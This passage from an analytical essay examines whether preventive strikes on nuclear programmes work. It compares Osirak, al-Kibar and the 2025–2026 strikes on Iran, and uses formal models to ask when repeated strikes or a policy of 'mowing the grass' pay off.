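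Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb. This complicates the earlier finding that a declining state may do better to wait, which came from an example where an attack caused seven periods of delay whenever it came. Suppose instead that an attack brings losses of 1, and that the delay shrinks from seven periods to four as the declining state waits until the last moment. The benefit of attacking at once is then 1.10, slightly more than the losses, whereas the benefit of a last-minute attack is only 0.99. But a government that attacks early has the least evidence that the programme is dangerous and the weakest case in international law.

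### Osirak: what Israel destroyed

Osirak was a 70-megawatt research reactor that France agreed in 1975 to sell to Iraq. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes on 7 June 1981, before it had begun to operate. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, but no Israelis.

Israel feared that Iraq would use the Osiraq reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Iraq could have done so. The CIA estimated that the reactor could have made about 1 kg of plutonium a year, Iraq 2 kg, France 4 kg and Israel 8 kg. At 5 kg for a sophisticated bomb, the lowest estimate would give one bomb every five years and the highest about three every two years. All these estimates are for what Iraq could have made if nobody had stopped it. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi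 staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says Iraq wanted the reactor for the know-how it would need if it later acquired an uninspected reactor that was better at making plutonium. On this account, the reactor Israel destroyed was more a place to train people than a source of bomb material.

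### What Iraq did after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom his government had imprisoned, and told him that their goal was now to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear centre. Both sets of figures measure effort, and a bigger programme does not necessarily finish sooner. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, describes the programme as grossly inefficient.

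Iraq also tried to make its nuclear programme harder to find and destroy. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, and it built up a uranium enrichment programme where they were not looking. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise factories, disperse them and hide the heat they gave off. It also taught them to design buildings with walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving a frame that builders could quickly fill in again.

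By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar thought the 1,000 centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994 and that Iraq would then have enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that it would have had enough for two by 1995. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to the 1991 war, and inspectors then dismantled what the bombing had missed.

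### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, has said that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett gives the most careful defence of the raid. He argues that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and turn to enriching uranium, which raised supply and engineering problems that Iraq could not solve by 1991. Dan Reiter sets out this argument and then disputes it.

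Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times as much as even the Israelis estimated. He adds that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 with or without the raid. A plutonium bomb needs explosive lenses to compress the core and a device to start the chain reaction, and Iraq's scientists had not yet mastered either. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is therefore weak evidence that the raid worked.

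Braut-Hegghammer reaches a more mixed conclusion, that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but also pushed it onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon.

The raid's effect therefore depends largely on whether Iraq would have started a secret programme anyway. Saddam certainly wanted a bomb before 1981. *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by Bennett Ramberg for the Arms Control Association, reports that Saddam repeatedly told aides so in private between 1978 and 1981. But the programme was drifting, with two of its senior scientists under arrest and a war with Iran consuming the country's money. Suppose the secret effort that began in 1981 would have produced a bomb in 1994. If Iraq would otherwise have begun the same effort in 1985, the raid brought the bomb four years closer. If it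 would instead have stuck with Osirak until inspectors caught it cheating, and then given up, the raid created the danger of an Iraqi bomb.

Much of the testimony comes from Iraqi scientists, who may have liked to present their work on the bomb as a response to an Israeli attack. One of them, Khidhir Hamza, also changed his account of whether Iraq could have deceived the inspectors. But ten weeks after the raid, American officials already thought the attack might have increased Iraq's interest in getting a bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes their State Department intelligence assessment, which also described the setback as temporary.

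Some defenders of the raid accept that the delay was temporary. *Striking Osirak*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, argues that even a short halt leaves time for something else to stop the programme. The 1991 war did stop it, but that war happened only because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which no Israeli planner could have counted on in 1981. The argument also assumes that the raid halted the programme. If Reiter is right, the raid enlarged it, and the war interrupted that larger programme.

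### Syria: a programme that did not return

In September 2007 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al-Kibar in Syria. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to limit what inspectors could learn from them, and did not rebuild. Few governments condemned the attack.

According to Ramberg, Syria did not build another reactor because it lacked the scientific capacity. North Korea still had the design, but it did not return to help, and Syria could make little use of the design alone. Syria may also have expected Israel to bomb any replacement, and civil war broke out there in 2011. The case shows that a single raid can be enough to stop a state that has bought a plant without learning how to build one. It is unclear, however, how much of the result was due to missing expertise and how much to fear of another raid or, later, to the war.

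### Iran in June 2025

Iran had a far larger programme than either Iraq or Syria, and its own engineers had built it. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* divides the Israeli targets into two groups. One was Iran's ability to produce weapon-grade uranium or plutonium, and the other its ability to turn that material into a weapon, which specialists call weaponisation. (The Institute is a Washington think tank that Albright founded.)

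The June 2025 strikes damaged Iran's enrichment programme most. The Institute counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Israel also killed more than a dozen of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, as the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports. In the same week Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

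The attacks left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium uncertain. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspections stopped when the attacks began, and the agency has not been able to locate the stock since. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* believe it survived. The Institute thinks that between 265 and 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow. Even the highest of those figures leave about 74 kg unaccounted for.

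Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. Iran has since told the IAEA that the plant was attacked, but the agency cannot check this because it does not know exactly where the plant is.

### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. The attack had much more serious consequences than the raid on Osirak. The three governments agreed a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, which President Trump extended indefinitely on 21 April, according to JINSA's *Iran War Update*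 (2026). By late November they had not formally ended the conflict.

Most of the strikes hit Iran's conventional forces. In satellite images, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab. At Bushehr, something hit a structure about 350 metres from the power reactor. The strikes on the nuclear programme concentrated on weaponisation, according to an Institute analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post, and did little new damage to the enrichment plants the attackers had already wrecked.

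In May the Institute published its assessment of that part of the campaign. It found that the strikes had ravaged important facilities, killed people central to the work and dealt a major setback to Iran's ability to develop a weapon, according to the summary in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026).

### Repairs and new sites up to December 2026

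Iran has been slow to repair its enrichment plants. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that inspectors noticed regular, unexplained activity at the bombed sites in February 2026. That activity may have been rubble clearance or equipment recovery rather than repair. In July, satellite images showed no restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. They did show repair work at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz.

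Iran is rebuilding Taleghan 2, a building at Parchin where experts think it carried out bomb experiments about twenty years ago. Israel has attacked the building at least twice since 2024. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* reported in September that Iran was rebuilding fast and adding blast protection.

Iran's Pickaxe Mountain complex lies under up to 100 metres of granite, probably too deep for the largest American conventional bombs to reach. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran says no nuclear work is going on inside but has not let inspectors in. In its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the Institute considers the complex a possible site for a rebuilt centrifuge programme, from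 making parts to enriching uranium.

The newest site is near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that building work became visible in December 2025, and that by 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, a perimeter wall and several checkpoints. The Institute does not rule out a nuclear purpose. An analyst at another think tank says the layout resembles Iranian missile bases, and from the overhead images a missile base seems at least as likely as a nuclear site.

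On 13 November the IAEA told its member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the undiscovered plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in June 2026, but they could learn nothing about enrichment there.

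### How long was the delay?

Published estimates of the damage to Iran's programme differ widely. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that a leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which the press described as showing a setback of a few months, was labelled "low confidence". *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports the American agencies' later view. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* contrasts the Israeli estimate with that of two independent experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis.

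| Who made the estimate | What they concluded | Party to the war? |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Limited effect | Yes |
| US intelligence agencies, summer 2025 and May 2026 | Iran needs one year to build a weapon, compared with nine months before June 2025 | Yes |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, 2025 | Iran's ability set back "many years" | Yes |
| Acton and Lewis | Iran could still build a weapon in a year | No |
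| Institute for Science and International Security, May 2026 | Major setback to weaponisation | No |
| IAEA, 2026 | Unable to verify the state of the programme | No |

A government that has just gone to war has reason to exaggerate what it achieved, which is grounds for caution about the Israeli estimate and CIA director John Ratcliffe's reported agreement with it. The agencies' one-year figure also comes from a party to the war, but it is more believable because it was unwelcome to the president they serve. The Institute belongs to neither side, although some of its information comes from the Israeli military. Iran, also a party to the war, may want outsiders to think that a surviving plant is in ruins, as Iraq did after 1981.

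The American figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. By that measure, the attacks of June 2025 added three months and the war of 2026 added nothing. If a period is a year and δ is 0.9, a three-month delay is worth about 0.07 in the earlier example, and a ten-year delay would be worth 1.88. Three months would therefore justify almost no attack, while ten years would justify even a fairly costly one.

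Part of the gap may arise because the two sides are measuring different things. A country might need a year to make one crude bomb and many years to rebuild an industry with 22,000 centrifuges. Albright was talking about the industry when he said in June 2026 that "the centrifuge program as it was no longer exists" (Iran International, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*, 2026). Both claims can be true, but if a single bomb would shift the balance of power, as Israel's leaders seem to believe, the shorter time is what matters.

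The disagreement about weaponisation is harder to reconcile. The slowest step sets the date of the first bomb, so if the strikes of 2026 had badly damaged that step, the estimated time to a bomb should have risen. The American agencies left it at one year. Perhaps they thought that the lost workshops were easy to replace, or that the surviving specialists could do the work elsewhere. The killings could also have affected the bomb's quality more than its date. Albright told Reuters (2026) that the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

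### What survived in each case

Albright summed up the effect of the killings by saying that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". This is the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. A lot more than knowledge survived in Iran, so its short rebuilding time doesn't prove that knowledge survives bombing.

| | Iraq after 1981 | Syria after 2007 | Iran after 2025 and 2026 |
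|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Nearly all survived | Few able to build a reactor | More than a dozen leading scientists killed in 2025, others in 2026, most staff probably alive |
| Bomb material | About 12 kg of highly enriched French fuel, under inspection | None known | 440.9 kg at 60% before the attacks, probably mostly intact |
| Equipment | Reactor destroyed, some pumps and heat exchangers reusable | Reactor destroyed | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out, number of spares unknown |
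| Foreign supplier | France declined to rebuild | North Korea did not rebuild | Not essential |

Iran's uranium stock probably shortens its path to a bomb the most. Enriching uranium to 60% takes more than nine-tenths of the work, by the standard measure, needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons. Iran could do the rest with a small fraction of the centrifuges it had before June 2025. If the bombs had destroyed the stock, the same engineers with the same designs would have had to rebuild much more of the industry first.

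Acton and Lewis's one-year estimate also depends on both knowledge and surviving equipment and material. They think Iran could restart surviving centrifuges, build new ones, open an undeclared plant and use the uranium it already has. Of these steps, only building new centrifuges depends mainly on knowledge, and even that takes machine tools and special materials. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the first attack, so nobody outside Iran can say how many finished machines or parts were in storage.

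Iraq comes closer to showing what people can do without the right equipment. Its scientists survived the raid, but most of what they knew concerned reactors, and after 1981 they had to learn to enrich uranium. Even with centrifuge technology bought from West Germany, they did not expect to finish until 1993 or 1994. Shortly before the 1991 war, Iraq also tried and failed to turn the French fuel into a bomb. Experienced staff allowed Iraq to start again, but after nearly ten years and with a much larger budget, it still had no bomb. Iran's engineers, unlike Iraq's or Syria's, already have experience with the technology they would be rebuilding.

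### Does an attack strengthen the will to build?

Besides lengthening the work, an attack can change when, or whether, the other government decides to do it. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that this effect depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state with little infrastructure may decide that starting again is too expensive. One that is partway there may give up or try harder. One that has mastered the whole process, and has powerful officials invested in it, may speed up. She named Iran in 2011 as an example of this last kind, because it could produce bomb material but its leaders did not seem to agree on building a weapon.

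Syria and Iraq fit this pattern, but Braut-Hegghammer already knew both cases when she proposed it. Iran since 2025 is a better test because it came afterwards, but so far the result is unclear. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September and cancelled them in November. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats against it continued, yet it was negotiating with the United States that month. Since then it has been rebuilding Taleghan 2 and has stepped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain.

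None of this proves that Iran has decided to build a bomb. A government that wanted only to protect its uranium might bar inspectors, because their reports would help an attacker find it. Saddam had the same worry before 2003. The work at Taleghan 2 is more suspicious, given what experts think happened there, but a state can restore a laboratory to keep open the option of building a bomb. The attacks also killed the leader who had held power since 1989, so Iran's intentions before June 2025 are a poor guide to what his successors want.

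Bombing has made nuclear intentions harder to observe. Before June 2025, inspectors regularly measured Iran's declared uranium. In September 2026, the IAEA's Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that it had been unable to verify the programme for more than a year and called this a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. Iraq's programme was also hidden after the 1981 bombing, and its size shocked inspectors ten years later. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a lower chance of detection makes secret arming more attractive and war on mere suspicion more likely.

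A change in Iran's intentions could easily outweigh the three months that the American agencies think the bombing added to the time Iran needs to build a bomb. Suppose that without the attacks Iran would have decided in mid-2028 to build one and finished it nine months later, in the spring of 2029. If the attacks persuade its leaders to decide a year earlier, Iran will have the bomb in mid-2028, nine months sooner than it would have without them. If the attacks instead frighten them into waiting until 2033, the delay will be more than five years, only three months of it because of the damage to the plants.

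## Repeated strikes as a standing policy

Israel has bombed the Taleghan 2 building near Tehran at least twice since 2024, and Iran is rebuilding it again. A declining state could make it a policy to strike whenever its rival is close to recovering. If each attack delays the rival by five years, attacking every five years would hold off the power shift for as long as the attacker continued the strikes.

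### The cost of never stopping

In the delay calculation, a strike costs the declining state K and spares it a loss of g in each of the next T periods. Suppose it strikes again each time the delay is about to run out. It pays K now, K again after T periods, K again after 2T periods and so on for ever. The total cost, valued today, is

K + δ^T K + δ^(2T) K + … = K/(1 − δ^T).

In return, its rival never gets ahead, so the declining state gains as much as it would from a permanent stop, gδ/(1 − δ). The policy pays if

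gδ/(1 − δ) > K/(1 − δ^T).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ^T turns this into the condition for a single strike, so the break-even delay is the same however often the state plans to attack. It is still seven periods when K = 1.5, g = 0.32 and δ = 0.9.

| Delay from each strike | Net gain from one strike | Total cost of striking for ever | Net gain from striking for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | −0.32 | 3.66 | −0.78 |
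| 7 periods | 0.00 | 2.88 | 0.00 |
| 10 periods | +0.38 | 2.30 | +0.58 |
| 12 periods | +0.57 | 2.09 | +0.79 |

If nothing changes between rounds, a strike worth making once is worth repeating each time the delay runs out, because the government faces the same choice again. If the delay is too short to justify the first strike, each further strike adds to the loss.

A very patient declining state compares the cost of strikes per period, K/T, with the loss they prevent per period, g. A strike every five periods costs 0.30 per period and prevents a loss of 0.32. At a δ of 0.99, keeping the rival down for ever is worth 31.68, but the strikes cost 30.61, about 97% of the benefit. In the standard model, war also stops the rise permanently, but the state has to fight only once.

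This arithmetic also assumes that the attacker always strikes in time. Suppose each strike delays the rival by ten periods, but each time there is a 10% chance that the rival finishes its weapon unnoticed before the next strike. The chance of getting through ten rounds is then only 35%. The policy is still worth 0.55, compared with 0.58 if no round ever fails, because failure is likely to come far in the future. Continuing to strike can therefore make sense even though the policy will almost certainly fail eventually.

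### When the target adapts

A government that has lost a plant has good reason to make the next one harder to hit. Suppose it spreads its work over more sites and digs deeper, so that successive strikes delay it by twelve, nine and six periods. Valued at the time of each strike, those delays are worth 2.07, 1.76 and 1.35. With K at 1.5, only the first two strikes are worthwhile. If later strikes would cause even shorter delays, the declining state stops after two, and the power shift comes 21 periods later than it would have without any attacks.

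A government that expected every strike to cause a twelve-period delay would have valued the policy at 0.79, but it is worth 0.64. The error is small because the shorter delays come far in the future. For a more patient state, with δ at 0.99, the error is very large. That state expects a gain of 18.5, but if the delays keep shrinking by three periods a round, it stops after the third strike with a gain of 3.5.

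Rising costs can also end the policy. If each strike delays the power shift by twelve periods but costs 0.2 more than the last, the fourth costs 2.1 and is no longer worth making.

Iran provides some evidence of both the damage strikes do and the recovery that follows. In *Five rounds with Iran in two years expose the gap*, Fox (2026) accepts that Israel and the United States did real damage to Iran's military industries, but notes that Iran was still firing missiles in June 2026. In *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*, published in October, Ben Ari (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report based on officials familiar with Western intelligence. The officials said Iran had kept its missile and drone factories through months of bombing and was refilling its stocks, partly with Russian help. The White House rejected this and said the strikes had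 destroyed the conventional shield around Iran's nuclear programme.

Missile production is weak evidence about T, since Iran might rebuild missile factories much faster than centrifuge halls. But it matters for K, because Iran uses missiles to inflict losses on its attackers. Vatanka (2026), in *Iran's New Security Doctrine and Its Old Dilemma*, describes a growing view in Western capitals that the war has left Iran more willing to take risks and less afraid of escalation. In June, despite the April ceasefire, Iran fired on Israel after an Israeli strike on a suburb of Beirut. If the officials quoted by Bloomberg are right, the attackers' losses in the next round will probably be at least as large as in the last, whereas they should be smaller if the White House is right.

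The target may also change its plans. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that Iran's ability to build a bomb, which it had not used, did not deter major attacks, and that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. Two years in one country's history can't establish that the capability caused the insecurity. Iranian leaders could still conclude that stopping just short of a bomb is the most dangerous choice, and then either give up the effort or try to build one quickly.

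A targeted state's best opportunity to hurry would be a period when the attacker is unable or unwilling to strike. On 8 October 2026 President Trump promised not to attack Iran before the November elections, so Iran could expect some quiet until then. War-weariness can keep an attacker from striking for much longer. After 1945 the American public had little desire for another war, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, although Soviet leaders had plenty of other reasons to hurry.

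### When the attacker learns faster

The attacker can also improve between rounds. It may destroy air defences that the target takes years to replace, watch where surviving staff go, or recruit informants among people frightened or angry after an attack. If these improvements keep every delay at ten periods despite the target's efforts, the attacker gains 0.38 from each strike and can continue the policy indefinitely.

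Learning can justify a strike that would not be worthwhile by itself. Suppose the first strike gains the attacker only six periods, for a net loss of 0.15, but teaches it enough that every later strike gains ten. The whole series is then worth 0.16. The rule that repetition cannot make a bad strike worthwhile therefore holds only if the strikes don't affect one another. This exception is easy to abuse, though, because supporters of almost any disappointing raid can claim that its lessons will improve the next one.

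The Jerusalem Post's *Israel hopes third Iran war will differ from Gaza conflict with Hamas* reports that some top Israeli officials hope Israel's advantages over Iran will spare it the endless rounds of fighting it has had in Gaza. Israel clearly has very good intelligence, given how many senior people it has found and killed in Iran. But knowing where a plant is does not help if bombs can't reach it, which may already be true of the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain. The attackers also have less information from inspectors than they had before June 2025.

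### The case for striking every time

Israel's standing policy is called the Begin doctrine, after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) describes it as a refusal to let states that seek Israel's elimination develop weapons of mass destruction. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* quotes Begin's statement that "this attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel".

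In practice the policy has had several aims. Kumaraswamy (2025), in *Israel Reinforces the Begin Doctrine*, writes of Israel "destroying, preventing or delaying" its adversaries' nuclear activities. Including delay makes it easy to declare success, because almost any damage causes some delay.

The best argument for the doctrine is that a government known to strike every time may deter its rival from rebuilding. Suppose a strike delays the rival by ten periods, so that it is worth repeating whenever the rival rebuilds. A rival that understands this expects to lose every new plant before the plant is of any use, so it has no reason to build one. The declining state then stops the rival permanently with one strike, for a net gain of 1.38 instead of the 0.58 it would get from bombing every ten periods.

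A policy of repeated strikes works only if the rival believes that the attacker will find the next plant and be able to destroy it. Each strike also has to cause at least the break-even delay, or the threat to repeat it is empty. The policy is therefore better suited to cases where rebuilding is slow. If the rival can use a copy to restore what it lost within weeks, the attacker would have to strike so often that it would ruin itself.

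Syria's failure to rebuild after 2007 fits the argument, though it has other possible explanations. Iraq after 1981 does not fit, because it hid its new programme and Israel never struck that programme. For more than forty years the doctrine mostly meant one raid on each of several countries, so its early record provides little evidence about the effects of bombing the same country repeatedly.

Ynet's *The next-generation version of the 'Begin Doctrine'* defends the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran by arguing that each came just before an irreversible nuclear milestone. In Iraq, that milestone cannot have been a bomb, because Iraq was still years away from having one. The article concedes that Israel still had to turn its military success against Iran into a lasting result.

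Some supporters of repeated strikes expect Iran's setbacks to add up. Stimson Center's *Israel's Strategic Consensus on Iran and Its Risks* describes Israel's campaigns as resting on the assumption that enough military losses will eventually force Iran to reconsider. If so, the tenth strike could achieve what the first nine did not, and a calculation that assumes every strike has the same effect would be wrong. The article gives two reasons to doubt this: outside pressure has often strengthened Iran's hardliners, and even heavy damage has not changed the country's long-term course. Supporters can always answer that the pressure has not yet been heavy enough, which makes their claim hard to disprove.

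### Mowing the grass

The Israeli political scientists Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir (2014) defended a more modest goal in their article on "mowing the grass", Israel's term for its recurring campaigns against armed groups such as Hamas. They thought that Israel could neither make peace with these groups nor destroy them without unacceptable consequences. But it could wear down their weapons and leadership every few years, gain some quiet, and perhaps deter them for a while. On this view, the groups' recovery after each campaign doesn't show that the policy has failed, because the campaigns aren't meant to prevent it.

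There is some evidence that punishment leads to periods of quiet. In *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024) used detailed records of incidents between Israel and Gaza to estimate how strongly each side responds to the other's attacks. They argue that both sides punish attacks to stay credible, which discourages larger attacks and produces lulls. But this doesn't show what an armed group builds during a lull.

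Critics of the policy have concentrated on Gaza. Crisis Group's *From Gaza to peace with Palestinians, Israel has no long-term strategy* (2021) argued during an earlier round of fighting there that it would leave the underlying problems in place and deepen the conflict. The American military analyst T.X. Hammes wrote an article on the policy's "demise" in 2014. Hammes (2023) returned to it in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, a few weeks after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel had fought several rounds in Gaza before the attack, and many of its officials believed that Hamas was deterred. The attack is strong evidence that a government can misjudge how much its rival has recovered, even when the rival is next door and under constant surveillance.

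The phrase has since spread to conflicts between states. The Yeshiva World's *Mowing The Lawn*, relaying a report from Israel's Channel 12, applies it to American strikes on Iran that hit a wider range of targets than earlier rounds, including tankers owned by the state oil company.

### Why rebuild what will be bombed?

It seems pointless for a group to acquire weapons that it knows a government will destroy, and for the government to attack if it knows the group will immediately rebuild. *Mowing the grass* (Gibilisco 2023) analyses this puzzle with a game that never ends. In the game, the government can see the group building before it decides whether to attack, and whatever the group builds lasts until the government destroys it.

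When attacking and building are both fairly expensive, Gibilisco finds three stable patterns:

- The government always attacks a strong group, so the group never builds. This is the outcome that defenders of the Begin doctrine hope for.
- The group always rebuilds, so the government gives up attacking.
- Each side acts unpredictably. The group sometimes builds because the government may not attack, and the government sometimes attacks because the group may not rebuild at once. This produces the familiar cycle without anyone wanting revenge or misjudging the other's strength.

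Changes in cost have odd effects on the cycle. A simplified version shows why. In each period when the group is strong, it gains 0.32 and the government loses the same amount, with δ at 0.9. Each side has to be indifferent between its two options, or it would always choose the same one.

| Costs | Chance per period that the government attacks a strong group | Chance per period that a weak group rebuilds | Share of time the group is strong |
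|---|---|---|---|
| Building costs 1, attacking costs 1.5 | 18% | 13% | 36% |
| Building costs 1.5, attacking costs 1.5 | 10% | 13% | 53% |
| Building costs 1, attacking costs 2 | 18% | 7% | 23% |

Making weapons more expensive leaves the group strong more often. The group will pay the higher price only if it expects to keep the weapons longer, so in the new equilibrium the government attacks less often. Making attacks more expensive leaves the group strong less often, because the government will keep attacking only if the group takes longer to rebuild.

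These percentages illustrate Gibilisco's reasoning and are not his estimates. He fitted the full model to data on rockets fired from Gaza and found that changing the government's incentives would affect the conflict comparatively little in the long run. Changing the group's incentives would lead it either to spend more time heavily armed or to attack more often.

I would be cautious about using these results as policy advice, because they depend on both sides adjusting until they are exactly indifferent. A government that blocks imports of rocket parts may simply face fewer rockets. The cycle also requires that the government can leave the group strong for a while and attack later. A declining state usually can't wait like that with a nuclear programme, because an attack may be too dangerous once its rival has the bomb. Missing one round of strikes can then end the policy, whereas in Gaza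 it meant more rockets until the next campaign.

### How a talent for raids can backfire

Schram showed that limited attacks, or hassling, can prevent a full war over a rise that is already under way. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram lets the rival decide how much to invest in its rise with only partial knowledge of how good the declining state is at hassling. In 2007, for example, Syria knew about Israel's 1981 raid but probably did not know that Israel had a cyberweapon that could disable Syria's air defences.

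A worked example shows how greater ability can hurt the state that has it. The rival starts with a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting over a stake worth 1. There is an 80% chance that the declining state loses little by hassling the rival with limited attacks and a 20% chance that it loses a lot. Only the declining state knows which is true. The rival chooses how many percentage points to add to its chance of winning. The declining state can accept this increase, go to war at once or use limited attacks to undo part of it. Its loss from these attacks rises with the square of the amount undone.

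| Declining state's known ability | Points the rival tries to add | Chance of war | Payoff if hassling is cheap | Payoff if hassling is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Twice as high | 30 | 20% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Higher, mainly in the expensive case | 24.5 | 0 | 0.610 | 0.600 |

When the declining state has little ability to hassle, the rival invests as much as it can without risking war. A declining state that loses little by hassling then does better than it would in a war, because the rival held back in case it faced the kind that loses more. When the ability doubles, the rival expects hassling rather than war in most cases, so it invests more and accepts a 20% risk of war. In the last row there is no war, but the two kinds of declining state behave more alike, so the rival can predict the response and take more of the benefit.

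Greater ability does not always have this effect. Schram notes that a state able to wreck every programme with almost no expense or losses might deter its rivals from starting one. But rivals may find countermeasures or accept enormous sacrifices. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that Pakistanis would eat grass and leaves to pay for a bomb.

Schram's model has only one investment and one response, so it doesn't cover a long campaign. But its logic suggests that an attacker with a standing policy of strikes would gradually lose its secrecy. Each strike shows the target something about the attacker's weapons, sources and willingness to use them, and once the attacker has exploited a computer flaw, the target can fix it. Repeated strikes therefore make the attacker more predictable and its methods less effective.

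Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* reaches a more favourable conclusion with a model in which the rising state knows whether its own aims are hostile and the declining state does not. Because the declining state can respond with limited attacks, the rising state can show good intentions by holding back, and full war does not occur. The value of limited attacks therefore seems to depend partly on what is uncertain. They help more when the declining state is unsure what its rival wants, and can do harm when the rival is unsure what the declining state will do.

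As Liu argues, inconclusive skirmishes can also make a full war less tempting, but they may have to be very destructive. Suppose that in Powell's example, skirmishes destroy the same share of the stake in every period, with or without a war. If the war itself would destroy 20% of the stake, the skirmishes would have to destroy about 19% to make the declining state prefer peace. Both states would survive, but together they would save very little by avoiding war.

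### Containment as a running cost

Between 1991 and 2003 the United States combined occasional strikes on Iraq with sanctions, weapons inspections, no-fly zones and troops stationed nearby. Coe models this containment as causing losses to both sides in every period. Containment makes Iraq much less likely to get a nuclear weapon, but only while the United States keeps it up. War also causes heavy losses, but Coe assumes that it ends the dispute. In his model, war follows if the two sides would lose more from containment than from war, under conditions that he argues held in Iraq.

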